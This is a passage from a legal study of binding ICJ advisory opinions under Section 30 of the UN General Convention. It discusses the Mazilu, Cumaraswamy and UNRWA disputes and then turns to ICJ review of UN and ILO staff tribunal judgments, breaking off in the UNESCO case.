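Judgments and decisive opinions do not bind states outside the dispute, but the Court relies on both in later proceedings. In its 1999 opinion on the Malaysian dispute, it held that the Secretary-General's finding on an expert's immunity creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. In 2025 the Court relied on this presumption when it set out the obligations of Israel, which had no part in the Malaysian dispute and was not bound by the 1999 opinion. It also extended the presumption to the UN's determination of which facilities are UN premises.

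An ordinary opinion can have a similar effect. In 2019 the Court advised that the United Kingdom had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius when it separated the Chagos Archipelago. Mauritius later brought a maritime dispute with the Maldives before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. According to the international lawyer Massimo Lando, the chamber gave binding effect to the Court's findings. The chamber's own language was more cautious, accepting that the opinion was not binding but holding that its findings had authority and "legal effect". Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this distinction made any difference to the Maldives, which had argued that sovereignty over the islands was still in dispute.

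Any advisory opinion may influence courts and governments that never promised to accept it. A clause like Section 30 adds only a treaty obligation for the two disputants, so neither can say that the Court merely gave advice.

### Can the Court order interim protection?

Provisional measures are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court decides a case. Article 41 of the Statute allows the Court to indicate them, and in 2001, in the *LaGrand* case between Germany and the United States, the Court held that they are binding. A UN official awaiting trial or a UN office facing closure may need such protection as urgently as a state.

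The Court has never ordered provisional measures in advisory proceedings. The argument that it could relies on its power under Article 68 to borrow rules from contentious cases.

The General Assembly mentioned both articles in March 1988, when it asked the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate over the PLO mission. In its order in *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the Court noted that this was not a formal request for provisional measures. It said it was "not appropriate, in the circumstances of the case", to consider whether it could order them in advisory proceedings. Instead, it shortened the timetable, with written statements due in 16 days and hearings less than three weeks after that. It also noted a separate Assembly resolution calling on the United States not to interfere with the mission.

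In *Separate Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1988), Stephen Schwebel objected to the reference to that resolution. The Assembly had asked only about the duty to arbitrate, but the resolution took a position on whether the mission could stay open, which was a matter for the arbitrators. Quoting it could not restrain the United States and might make the Court appear to have prejudged the issue. Schwebel suggested that the Court had quoted it because it was "unable to indicate provisional measures in this advisory proceeding". These words sometimes help opponents of such measures, but they could refer to all advisory proceedings or only to that one. The order itself did not settle whether the Court can indicate such measures in such proceedings.

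The question arose again after Israel's parliament voted in October 2024 to end the operations of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The General Assembly requested an opinion in December "with the utmost urgency". The President of the Court set the deadline for written statements at 28 February 2025, about a month after the ban was due to take effect.

Haris Huremagić, a doctoral candidate in Geneva, argued in *UNRWA, Gaza and the Recent Request for an Advisory Opinion* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that the Court could order provisional measures on its own initiative when an advisory opinion serves to settle a dispute. On this view, the closer the proceedings come to a contentious case, the more of the contentious procedure the Court should apply. Huremagić saw good reason to make provisional measures available under the General Convention because its advisory route replaces a lawsuit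 that the UN cannot bring.

Juan José Quintana had taken the opposite view in a 2015 treatise on litigation before the Court. According to Huremagić, he argued that advisory proceedings have no parties whose rights need protection and do not lead to the "final decision" that Article 41 presupposes.

Quintana's objection is convincing for ordinary opinions, but Huremagić has the better argument for opinions under Section 30, because the UN and the member have rights under the General Convention and have promised to accept the opinion as decisive. Huremagić did not expect the Court to order measures in the UNRWA proceedings, however, because the Assembly had asked a broad question and referred to the General Convention only in the preamble to its resolution.

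Neither argument settles whether an interim order would bind the member. Section 30 requires it to accept "the opinion given by the Court", and an interim order is not an opinion. The Court might extend its reasoning in *LaGrand*, where it held that provisional measures must be binding if they are to protect its ability to settle a dispute. But that case had parties and was to end in a judgment, unlike an advisory proceeding. The parties to a new treaty could avoid the problem by promising to comply with interim orders as well as the final opinion. Section 21 of the UN–US Headquarters Agreement contains a comparable promise for the interim decisions of arbitrators.

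Without provisional measures, the UN has to rely on speed and voluntary restraint. The Court's speed is unpredictable. Both the 1988 request and the ILO's request on the right to strike invoked the rule on urgent opinions, but the Court answered the first within eight weeks and the second after about two and a half years. Voluntary restraint worked better in 1998, when the Economic and Social Council called on Malaysia to have the lawsuits against the UN expert stayed until the Court gave its opinion. Malaysia informed the Court that hearings in three of the four cases had been postponed until February 1999 and that the plaintiffs would support further delays. The plaintiffs' cooperation may have mattered as much as the Council's appeal.

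### Does binding effect distort the advisory function?

Section 30 uses the advisory procedure for something very close to adjudication, but Oellers-Frahm explains that the founders of the Permanent Court wanted to keep the two apart. Critics can also cite the Court's 1956 statement that binding effect goes beyond the scope of an advisory opinion under the Charter and the Statute. If the states that wrote those texts had wanted the Court to settle disputes with international organisations, they could have said so there instead of leaving smaller groups of states to add this function through other treaties.

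John Bassett Moore was troubled by the freedom to reject the Court's advice. A binding-opinion clause removes that freedom, so the historical argument does not entirely favor one side.

The Court's answer to the objection is that the clause affects what the parties do after the opinion, not how the judges reach it. This fits the Court's general approach. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory* describes the advisory and contentious procedures as substantially similar in the Court's practice, and cites the Permanent Court's view that a court must follow the essential rules of judicial activity even when it gives advice. In 1927 a committee of that Court's judges went further and concluded that the difference between advisory and contentious cases is "only nominal" where there are contending parties. The Permanent Court then changed its rules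 so that, in some advisory proceedings, the states concerned could appoint judges ad hoc, who sit only for a particular case.

The answer is sound for the judges' work but less reassuring for a state that has to accept the result. If the procedure stays advisory, the state may receive a binding ruling without all the rights of a respondent. In a contentious case, for instance, a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint a judge ad hoc. The present rules extend this right to advisory proceedings on a legal question "actually pending between two or more States", wording that does not cover a difference between the UN and a member.

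The Court can use Article 68 to reduce the disadvantage. In 1998 Malaysia submitted written comments on the other participants' statements, spoke in two rounds of hearings and obtained copies of all the documents the UN had filed. A state would have a stronger guarantee if the treaty or the Court's rules gave it a right to these opportunities.

Lando, in *Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice in Respect of Disputes*, does not accept that settling disputes is foreign to the advisory function, and argues that the Court should openly give opinions on the main points of pending disputes between states, even if one of them has not consented. A binding-opinion clause departs much less from the usual division between giving advice and settling disputes than Lando's proposal does, because the disputants have agreed to the procedure in advance.

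### Should organisations be able to appear as parties?

Ago criticized "binding" opinions and proposed instead to amend Article 34 of the Statute so that the UN could sue and be sued.

Ago invited responses, and a 1992 letter in the *American Journal of International Law* called his argument "highly persuasive" and agreed that the Statute would have to change. But it listed several matters that the UN would need to settle first.

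The first issue was who could decide to sue. The letter favoured the General Assembly, partly because litigation costs money and partly because members would be less likely to dispute a decision they had all taken part in. Under Section 30, however, the Economic and Social Council could send the Malaysian dispute to the Court without involving the Assembly.

The UN would also have to choose whether to limit its new capacity to subjects on which it can already obtain a "binding" opinion or extend it to any legal dispute. Amending Article 34 would not by itself let the UN bring a case against a state. The state would still have to consent, either by special agreement for each case or in advance, perhaps through an amendment to the General Convention.

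Deciding who would control the litigation was harder. The UN's Legal Counsel could choose advocates and prepare pleadings, but someone would have to decide whether to seek interim measures or claim damages. According to the letter, the Assembly was a poor choice because such decisions need confidentiality. The letter suggested that a small committee of the Assembly advise the Secretary-General, whose decisions the full Assembly could not later reopen. Advisory proceedings involve fewer of these choices because the requesting body has already fixed the question.

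Finally, the letter proposed that the UN formally commit itself to treat judgments as binding, because Article 94 of the Charter imposes the duty to comply on UN members, not on the UN itself. Section 30 already binds both the organisation and the state.

These are reasons to draft the amendment carefully rather than to reject it. It would give both sides the rules on finality, interpretation and revision that decisive opinions lack. It might also help member states more than Section 30 does, because if the UN could be a respondent, a government with a complaint could file its own case instead of persuading a UN organ to request an opinion. The letter dealt mainly with the UN as a claimant.

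States have never amended the Court's Statute. They were more flexible when they designed the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which admits some parties that are not states. In 2000, for example, Chile and the European Community brought a swordfish dispute before one of its chambers.

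## How has Section 30 worked in disputes between the UN and its members?

Since 1946 the International Court of Justice has given only one opinion that a state had to accept as decisive under Section 30 of the General Convention. It gave that opinion in 1999, in the dispute between the UN and Malaysia. UN organs also asked the Court about the Convention during disputes with Romania in 1989 and Israel in 2024, but they did not invoke Section 30, so the Court gave ordinary advisory opinions.

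### Romania and Dumitru Mazilu

In 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Dumitru Mazilu, Romania's nominee, to a sub-commission of experts on discrimination and minorities. Romania was then a communist dictatorship under Nicolae Ceaușescu. In 1985 the sub-commission asked Mazilu to write a report on human rights and youth, but he did not appear at its next session, in August 1987. The Romanian mission in Geneva said he had suffered a heart attack.

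Mazilu gave a different account in letters to the UN, which the Court summarised in its opinion, *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989). He wrote that the authorities had forced him to retire from his government posts and would not let him travel. He also said that a Foreign Ministry commission had asked him in February 1988 to give up the report voluntarily, and that he had refused. Romania then offered the UN a report by another Romanian, Ion Diaconu. UN officials replied that only the Sub-Commission or a higher body could replace Mazilu. That August, the UN sent Mazilu telegrams that never arrived, and its information centre in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat told the UN that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

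The legal question was whether Mazilu had any protection under Section 22 of the General Convention, which gives "experts on missions" the immunities they need to work independently. Romania argued that a rapporteur is not such an expert because he works for the UN only occasionally. It added that even an expert has no immunities in his own country and gains them only when he leaves on a journey connected with the mission. On this reading, a government could deny one of its nationals all protection by keeping him at home.

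Romania had also made a reservation to Section 30. Like the Soviet reservation to the 1947 convention on specialised agencies, it required the consent of all parties to each referral and rejected the duty to accept an opinion as decisive. In January 1989 the government told the UN that it opposed any request for an advisory opinion.

The Sub-Commission had obtained advice from the UN's lawyers about the reservation before it voted, in September 1988, to propose a request. The proposal then needed approval from two higher bodies, and support for it declined along the way. The Sub-Commission approved it by 16 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, and the Commission on Human Rights by 26 to 5, with 12 abstentions. In May 1989 the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which had the power to make the request, adopted it by 24 votes to 8, with 19 abstentions. Fewer than half of the Council's 54 members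 voted in favour.

ECOSOC's resolution concluded that a "difference", the word used in Section 30, had arisen between the UN and Romania. But it based the request on Article 96 of the UN Charter alone and did not mention Section 30. This allowed the Court to answer, because Romania's reservation excluded the settlement procedure in a different treaty and could not change ECOSOC's power under the Charter to ask for advice. The Court's jurisdiction under Article 96 does not depend on the consent of the state concerned, because the advice is for the UN organ that asks. The Court also considered whether answering would circumvent the principle of consent, and found no compelling reason to decline.

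The UN gave up the possibility of a decisive opinion by avoiding Section 30. This made little difference, because Romania had already entered a reservation refusing to accept one. Even without the reservation, the opinion would probably not have been decisive, because the Court stressed that ECOSOC had neither referred to Section 30 nor intended to invoke it.

On 15 December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. An expert can be on a mission without travelling, and Section 22 protects him against his own state as well as others. Whether the section applies depends on the nature of the person's work, not on their administrative position.

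Romania sent the Court a written statement but did not speak at the hearings, where only the UN and the United States appeared. Romania's later conduct is not evidence of the opinion's effect, because Ceaușescu's government fell a week after the Court delivered it. Mazilu briefly held a senior post in the new leadership. The UN had already circulated his report on youth while the request was pending.

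### Malaysia and Param Cumaraswamy

In 1994 the Commission on Human Rights appointed Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, as its special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. A special rapporteur is an unpaid expert who investigates a subject and reports to the UN. In November 1995 the British magazine *International Commercial Litigation* published "Malaysian Justice on Trial". The article quoted Cumaraswamy as saying that one commercial case looked like a "glaring example of judge-choosing", although he had not finished investigating it. He also spoke of widespread complaints that powerful business figures could manipulate the courts.

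Between December 1996 and November 1997, several companies, a businessman and a lawyer brought four defamation suits against him. They claimed 280 million ringgit in total, or about US$112 million by the UN's conversion at the time.

The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, stated in a note in March 1997 that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his UN mission and was therefore immune. A few days later Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate with the High Court in Kuala Lumpur that did not mention Annan's note and stated that Cumaraswamy was immune "only" for words spoken in the course of his mission. This left the judge to decide the point in dispute, whether the interview was part of the mission. UN lawyers had seen a draft of the certificate and objected to it, but the minister refused to change the text.

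In June 1997 the High Court refused to dismiss the first suit. The judge regarded Annan's note as merely "an opinion" and the minister's certificate as a "bland statement". She also held that the Mazilu opinion did not bind a national court. The Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, refused permission to appeal in February 1998 and called Cumaraswamy "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

#### The route to the Court

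The UN's Legal Counsel, Hans Corell, first raised Section 30 with Malaysia in July 1997, and Annan mentioned it to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, that November. Annan then sent a Canadian lawyer, Yves Fortier, to Kuala Lumpur to seek agreement on a joint submission to the Court. Malaysia preferred to settle out of court. The UN drafted terms, and the government had the lawsuits suspended during the talks. But after a second visit in July 1998, Fortier concluded that Malaysia would neither settle nor join in a submission. The government still acknowledged the UN's right to use Section 30 and did not oppose a request through ECOSOC.

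#### The argument over the question

Annan proposed asking the Court two questions. The first was whether the Secretary-General had "exclusive authority" to determine that an expert had spoken in the course of a mission. The second was whether, if so, a government had to give effect to that determination in its courts and pay any resulting costs. A positive answer would have settled the matter for every UN expert in every country that had joined the Convention.

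After informal consultations, ECOSOC's vice-president submitted a new text with a different question, which the Council adopted without a vote on 5 August 1998. The Council asked whether Section 22 applied in Cumaraswamy's case, taking into account the circumstances Annan had described, and what Malaysia's legal obligations were "in this case". Malaysia's observer did not comment on the new question.

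Before the Court, however, Malaysia argued that the judges should consider only the issue of exclusive authority, since that was its actual difference with the UN. It said ECOSOC was "merely a vehicle" for bringing the difference to the Court and could not alter it. The Solicitor General also argued that "applicability" was narrower than "application", so the Court could say whether Section 22 covered a person in Cumaraswamy's position, but not whether Annan had been right about the interview.

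The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. ECOSOC was the organ entitled to make the request, so neither Malaysia nor the Secretary-General could determine the request's wording. ECOSOC clearly wanted to know whether Annan's finding was correct. In a separate opinion, Judge Shigeru Oda listed the change of wording first among the "peculiarities" of the case.

Malaysia's argument had some merit. Section 30 obliges a state to accept an opinion on a legal question involved in a particular difference, and an organ that could ask about anything might extend that obligation without the state's agreement. But ECOSOC's question plainly concerned the dispute over Cumaraswamy, and Malaysia was present when the Council adopted it. The new wording also hurt the UN in one respect, because the Court recognised only a strong presumption in favour of the Secretary-General's finding, not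 the exclusive authority that Annan had wanted.

#### What the Court decided

The six findings in the opinion of 29 April 1999 all answered ECOSOC's question, but several read much like orders to a losing party.

| Finding | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22 was applicable in Cumaraswamy's case | 14–1 | Koroma |
| He was immune from legal process for his words in the interview | 14–1 | Koroma |
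| The government should have told the Malaysian courts of Annan's finding | 13–2 | Oda, Koroma |
| The courts should have decided promptly on immunity before anything else | 14–1 | Koroma |
| Cumaraswamy must not bear any costs imposed by the Malaysian courts | 15–0 | None |
| The government must send the opinion to the Malaysian courts | 13–2 | Oda, Koroma |

The majority concluded that the interview was part of the mission because special rapporteurs routinely speak to the press about their investigations and the article repeatedly identified Cumaraswamy by his UN title. Another reason was that the Commission on Human Rights had renewed his mandate in 1997, when it already knew about the article and the litigation. The Court did not consider whether his remarks were fair or well expressed.

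Malaysia argued that it was too early to discuss its obligations. It said that it had to respect any immunity that existed but could choose how, and that it had not yet failed to do so because its courts had not reached a final decision. The Court replied that immunity protects an expert from the trial itself, so requiring him to go through one to establish his immunity would defeat its purpose. The Malaysian courts should therefore have decided the question at the outset. Their independence from the government made no difference, because international law treats the conduct of a state's courts as the conduct of the state.

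Judge Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone alone voted against immunity, and he opposed every other finding except the one on costs. Oda accepted that Cumaraswamy was immune but voted against both findings about what the government had to tell its courts. The judges were therefore most divided over the duties of the executive, the part of the state that the UN could most easily press to act.

The Court pointed out that the plaintiffs could still bring claims against the UN itself under Section 29, the Convention's provision on private claims. Corell later said that these claims would normally go to arbitration.

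#### What Malaysia did next

Malaysia's government sent the opinion to its courts within five weeks. The Foreign Ministry informed the registrar of the Federal Court on 27 May 1999, and the Attorney General informed the Chief Justice on 1 June, according to ECOSOC's *Provisional summary record of the 51st meeting* (2000). The Court's last finding literally required no more than this. In July, ECOSOC noted Malaysia's stated commitment to abide by the opinion, but stressed in *Applicability of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities* (1999) that the country had to make "further efforts" to ensure respect for the immunity.

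The lawsuits continued. In October 1999 a High Court registrar refused to strike out the suit by two companies, Insas and Megapolitan Nominees. The registrar held that the International Court's opinion did not bind the High Court, the news site Malaysiakini reported in *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed*. Cumaraswamy had to file a defence for a full trial.

ECOSOC debated the matter on 16 December 1999. Corell wanted the foreign minister to issue a new certificate confirming that the Court had upheld Annan's finding and that Malaysia had to give effect to the immunity. Malaysian law already allowed the minister to certify facts relevant to immunity. The UN had also billed Malaysia for the $110,996.91 it had spent on Cumaraswamy's defence, according to the United Nations (1999) press release on the meeting.

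Malaysia's representative, Mohammad Kama, answered that the suits were between private parties and that the government could not direct independent judges to accept the opinion, which would be especially awkward in a case about an expert on judicial independence. The government would see how the proceedings developed before deciding on a certificate. Kama also complained that if the Secretary-General could determine whether a rapporteur had acted within his mandate, governments could hardly hold a view of their own, and an immunity meant to be limited would become absolute.

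The representative of Finland, speaking for the European Union, said that Malaysia had failed to accept the opinion as decisive. She had the better case, because a certificate would have given the judges evidence rather than an instruction, and the Court had already rejected the idea that judicial independence excused the state. Kama cited the March 1997 certificate as proof of the government's good faith, but that certificate did not mention Annan's finding, and the Court had treated the omission as part of Malaysia's breach.

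The debate produced no decision, and the Council kept the matter on its agenda. The Council's president complained that Annan's latest letter had reached the members only that morning, and only in English. Canada supported efforts to secure compliance but saw no need for immediate action.

The first clear success came on 7 July 2000, when Judge R. K. Nathan of the High Court allowed Cumaraswamy's appeal against the registrar's decision in *Insas Bhd and Another v. Dato’ Param Cumaraswamy* (2000). Nathan held that the International Court's opinion bound the High Court, and struck out the suit. In *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur*, the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, welcomed the ruling and described the International Court's opinion as binding.

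However, Nathan also ordered each side to pay its own costs, and gave reasons that went well beyond costs. According to the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers* (Cumaraswamy, 2001), the judge accused Cumaraswamy of making disparaging statements, denying the plaintiffs a hearing and being incapable of an independent view. Nathan added that the UN should have chosen a foreigner to comment on Malaysia's judges. Cumaraswamy was hardly a neutral witness, but Annan also objected, writing to the president of ECOSOC that the UN found the grounds "unacceptable" and protesting to Mahathir.

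It is less clear that the costs order contradicted the International Court's opinion. The Court had said that Cumaraswamy must not bear costs "imposed upon him by the Malaysian courts, in particular taxed costs", which are the costs a court assesses and orders one party to pay. Nathan did not make him pay the plaintiffs' lawyers. Annan read the Court's phrase more broadly, as covering everything Cumaraswamy had to spend on his defence. Even on that reading, the Malaysian state, not the plaintiffs, had to cover the expense, so the government could have complied by paying the UN's bill. Cumaraswamy's reports for 2001 and 2002 do not mention any such payment, so Malaysia may have done less to carry out this finding than any other, although it was the only one on which all fifteen judges agreed.

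Nathan's ruling did not settle the three remaining suits. In March 2001 another High Court judge, Hamid Said, indicated that he did not consider himself bound by the opinion, according to Cumaraswamy's solicitors. In May, Said was still preparing one of the suits for trial. But the plaintiffs had begun to withdraw, as Malaysiakini reported in *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*. The lawyer V. K. Lingam and the businessman Vincent Tan filed notices to discontinue their suits that month, and two companies in the MBf group followed. Cumaraswamy (2002) wrote that the plaintiffs had withdrawn all three suits by June 2001, more than two years after the opinion. The litigation had lasted about four and a half years.

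#### Did the opinion make the difference?

Malaysia complied only partly with the International Court's opinion. One of its courts followed the opinion, and the government passed it on but did no more than the minimum. The immunity took full effect only when private plaintiffs chose to stop pursuing their cases. The International Commission of Jurists therefore went too far when it wrote in *Malaysia* (2001), part of a survey of attacks on judges and lawyers, that the country was acting "in defiance" of the Court.

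There is some evidence that the decisive opinion carried more weight in Malaysia than an ordinary one. The High Court dismissed the Mazilu opinion as not binding in 1997, but a judge of the same court held in 2000 that the 1999 opinion was binding. The comparison is imperfect because the 1999 opinion dealt with Malaysia's own conduct and the lawsuits before the judge, which would make it harder for a domestic court to ignore regardless of Section 30. The registrar and Hamid Said were also unpersuaded, so Malaysian judicial officers never agreed on the clause's effect.

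The plaintiffs' motives are harder to establish. Cumaraswamy thought they had finally realised that he was immune. He had also applied to the Federal Court to have the suits dismissed, and Malaysia had a new Chief Justice, who had promised to restore public confidence in the courts. Any of these could have persuaded the plaintiffs that they would lose.

Cumaraswamy's immunity probably helped him, though it took a long time. The other people sued over the same article had no UN immunity, so their cases offer a rough comparison. The lawyer Tommy Thomas and his firm settled out of court. The suit against Raphael Pura, a correspondent for the *Asian Wall Street Journal*, was still pending when the plaintiffs dropped the last case against Cumaraswamy.

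### Israel and UNRWA

The dispute over UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, is a harder test of the Convention because the UN objects to measures taken by Israel's own parliament and government. In October 2024, the parliament passed laws that banned the agency from operating in Israel and prohibited Israeli officials from dealing with it. That December, the General Assembly voted by 137 to 12, with 22 abstentions, to request an advisory opinion.

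The request's preamble referred to a possible "difference" under the General Convention, but the request did not invoke Section 30. The Assembly's question also went far beyond the Convention, to matters Section 30 does not cover, such as humanitarian aid and the law of occupation. A request under Section 30 would have had to be narrower, or to separate the questions about UN immunities from the rest.

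In its opinion of 22 October 2025, the Court referred to Section 30 as the proper channel for disputes about the Convention, and noted that Israel had made no reservation to it. Unlike Romania in 1989, Israel had therefore promised to accept a decisive opinion, but the Assembly had not asked for one. The request's reference to a "difference" is weak grounds for placing it under Section 30, because ECOSOC used the same word in the Mazilu case and the Court still treated that request as resting on Article 96 alone.

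Israel did not change its policy. In December 2025 its parliament amended the law to cut off electricity and water to UNRWA's facilities, and the authorities seized the agency's compound in the Sheikh Jarrah district of East Jerusalem. The UN considers East Jerusalem occupied territory, while Israel regards all of Jerusalem as its own.

On 8 January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a letter that he could refer Israel to the International Court of Justice unless it repealed the laws and returned UNRWA's property (Nichols 2026, *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court*, Reuters). Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, replied that his government was "not fazed" by the threat and accused Guterres of defending an organisation whose staff had taken part in terrorism. The UN had dismissed nine UNRWA employees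 who may have been involved in the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Guterres relied on the General Convention in the letter, writing that Israel still had to grant UNRWA and its personnel the privileges and immunities in that treaty, according to a passage quoted in Al Jazeera's *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to ICJ*. It is unclear whether he named Section 30. Nichols did not mention the clause and told readers that advisory opinions are not binding. That is true of the October 2025 opinion, but it would be misleading about a referral under Section 30, the obvious way to carry out the threat.

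Secretary-General António Guterres could not request an advisory opinion himself, because the request would have to come from an authorised organ. The United Nations said he brought Israel's actions to the attention of the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council. Either body could ask the Court directly, though a permanent member might be able to block a request in the Security Council.

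The letter had no visible effect on Israel's conduct. Israeli authorities then demolished the Sheikh Jarrah compound, which Guterres condemned in the UN statement *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah*. On 25 August 2026 Israeli forces took over UNRWA's training centre at Kalandia, where the agency had taught trades to young refugees for more than 70 years. Guterres's spokesperson again called this a breach of the Charter and the General Convention. Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026) quoted his demand that Israel leave the premises but mentioned no plan to go to the Court. It is uncertain whether a UN organ has since acted on the threat.

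In October 2025 the Court explained what the Convention requires of Israel. Under Section 30, the UN could request a second opinion on whether particular acts, such as the seizure of the Kalandia centre, breached the Convention. Israel would have a treaty obligation to accept that opinion, though it could still refuse, as it has refused to follow the first.

The UN would also take a risk, because Section 30 would oblige it to accept the Court's answer on any point decided for Israel. This could happen if, for instance, the question extended to the alleged abuse of UNRWA's immunities. The risk may be one reason for the UN's caution, though the UN has not said so publicly.

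### How far can one completed case be a guide?

Malaysia was a fairly easy state to bind. It had joined the Convention without a reservation, did not oppose the request and told the Court that it would have to accept the opinion. To comply, the government needed only to help a private defendant in its courts and perhaps pay a modest bill, with no law to repeal or property to return. Compliance still took more than two years, so the UN should expect much more resistance from a government that has to reverse a major policy. The case is weaker evidence about a state that wants to comply and only needs an authoritative reading of the treaty, since Malaysia disagreed with the Court's reading even after the opinion.

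Most of the delay arose outside the Court, which gave its opinion less than nine months after ECOSOC requested it. The UN had spent more than two and a half years on diplomatic notes and negotiations before the request, and the Malaysian courts took another two years after the opinion. A better clause could shorten the negotiations by setting a deadline for them, but the time taken in national courts depends on domestic law. Malaysia's legislation gave effect to the Convention but evidently did not make clear to judges what to do with an opinion of the International Court.

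The small number of requests is difficult to interpret. Governments may have settled other disputes quietly because they knew that the UN could go to the Court, in which case Section 30 has worked better than the number of requests suggests. But the UN may also have dropped good claims because it could not get enough votes or did not want to offend a member. The threat of a referral is documented in two disputes. Malaysia responded by negotiating for several months, but the talks failed. Israel publicly dismissed the threat.

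The UN has also never had to accept a decisive opinion against itself, because the Court upheld its main legal position in all three disputes. If the Court found that an official or expert had no immunity, the Secretary-General would have to stop claiming immunity and let the case proceed in a national court, perhaps one the UN did not trust.

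## Why could the Court once review staff tribunal judgments, and why did that end?

Disputes between the UN and its members have produced only one decisive opinion, so most of the Court's experience with binding opinions comes from employment cases. Between 1956 and 2012, the Court gave five opinions on judgments of administrative tribunals, which decide disputes between international organisations and their staff. It upheld the tribunal each time. The UN abolished its review procedure in 1995 because it had helped almost nobody, and the ILO abolished the remaining one in 2016 because it was unfair to employees.

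### Why governments wanted a review procedure

International organisations are immune from suit in national courts, so their staff cannot challenge a dismissal there. The League of Nations set up a tribunal for its staff in 1927 and made the judgments final, partly to avoid vexatious proceedings. At the League's last session, in 1946, its Assembly refused to pay compensation that the tribunal had awarded to 11 former League employees and two from the ILO. The Assembly argued that the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction by examining the Assembly's decisions. No court had the power to test that argument, so the refusal stood, as the Secretary-General recounted in the United Nations' *Review of the Procedure Provided for under Article 11 of the Statute* (1994).

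The ILO took over the tribunal and wanted to avoid a similar conflict. In October 1946 the International Labour Conference added Article XII to the tribunal's Statute. This article allowed the International Court of Justice to rule on certain challenges to the tribunal's judgments.

The UN created its own tribunal in 1949, also with no right of appeal, and soon faced the same dispute. In the early 1950s the Secretary-General dismissed American staff who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communist ties. The tribunal awarded several of them compensation, and some governments objected to paying. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the Assembly could refuse to pay the awards.

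In July 1954 the Court advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse on any ground to give effect to the tribunal's compensation awards. The tribunal was an independent judicial body, so its judgments were res judicata and bound the UN. The Assembly could provide for review of future judgments by amending the tribunal's statute. But the Court thought the Assembly itself could hardly act as the reviewing judge, particularly since the UN was a party to the disputes. In 1955 the Assembly added Article 11 to the statute, which gave the Court a role in reviewing judgments.

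Both procedures existed mainly so that governments could challenge unacceptable judgments before the Court instead of in a political assembly, which might simply set them aside. The Secretary-General explained in 1984 that they were not primarily meant to give staff or management another level of appeal. This helps to explain why the ILO's version gave employees no role.

### How the two procedures worked

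An ILO review began after the tribunal had ruled against an organisation. If the organisation's executive board thought the tribunal had wrongly accepted jurisdiction or made a serious procedural mistake, the board asked the Court whether the judgment was valid. The Court's answer bound the organisation and the employee. An employee who lost before the tribunal could not start a review.

From 1949 the ILO opened its tribunal to other organisations, and an annex to the tribunal's Statute gave their executive boards the same right to challenge judgments. But the Court stressed in its 2012 opinion that the power to request advisory opinions had to come from the General Assembly, and that the ILO could not give it to its own organs or to other institutions. By 2015 the tribunal served 59 organisations, many of them outside the UN system. According to Suedi (2025) in *Staff Members*, a study of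 the individual's place before the Court, the ILO's repeal of Article XII affected only 11 UN specialised agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The European Patent Organisation, which has been the defendant in more of the tribunal's judgments than any other body, could not have used Article XII.

The UN procedure had an extra stage, in which a member state, the Secretary-General or the employee could apply to the Committee on Applications for Review of Administrative Tribunal Judgements. Its members were the states that had served on the General Committee, the Assembly's steering body, at the latest regular session. The Committee on Applications decided whether the application had a substantial basis and, if so, asked the Court for an opinion. The Secretary-General then had to either give effect to the opinion or ask the tribunal to meet again and, in conformity with the opinion,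 confirm its judgment or give a new one.

| Point | ILO tribunal, Article XII | UN tribunal, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1946–2016 | 1955–1995 |
| Who could seek review | The organisation's executive board | A member state, the Secretary-General or the employee |
| Who decided to ask the Court | The same board | The Committee on Applications |
| Grounds | The tribunal wrongly confirmed its jurisdiction; fundamental fault in the procedure | The tribunal exceeded its jurisdiction; it failed to exercise its jurisdiction; it erred on a question of law about the UN Charter; fundamental procedural error that caused a failure of justice |
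| Effect of the opinion | "Shall be binding" | The Secretary-General carried it out, or the tribunal conformed to it |
| Opinions | 2 | 3 |

Neither procedure allowed the Court to rehear the whole case. An ILO organisation could argue only that the tribunal should not have decided the case or had decided it unfairly, not that it had misjudged the facts or misapplied the staff rules. The UN's grounds were somewhat wider because they included errors about the Charter.

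The Court explained in 1973 that a procedural error was fundamental if it deprived the employee of a fair hearing, for example by denying an impartial tribunal, a decision within a reasonable time, a chance to answer the other side, equality with the opponent or a reasoned judgment. The Court itself had difficulty meeting the equality requirement when it reviewed these cases.

### The UNESCO case

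In 1954 UNESCO employed four Americans named Duberg, Leff, Wilcox and Bernstein, who had refused to cooperate with a US government board that investigated the loyalty of Americans in international organisations. UNESCO's Director-General concluded that they lacked the integrity their posts required and did not renew their fixed-term contracts. All four complained to the ILO tribunal, which ruled in their favour in 1955 and awarded them compensation.

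UNESCO's Executive Board used Article XII to challenge the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal could hear only complaints that an organisation had breached an employee's terms of appointment or the staff regulations. UNESCO argued that a fixed-term contract ends on its last day, so the four had no right to renewal and could not allege a breach.

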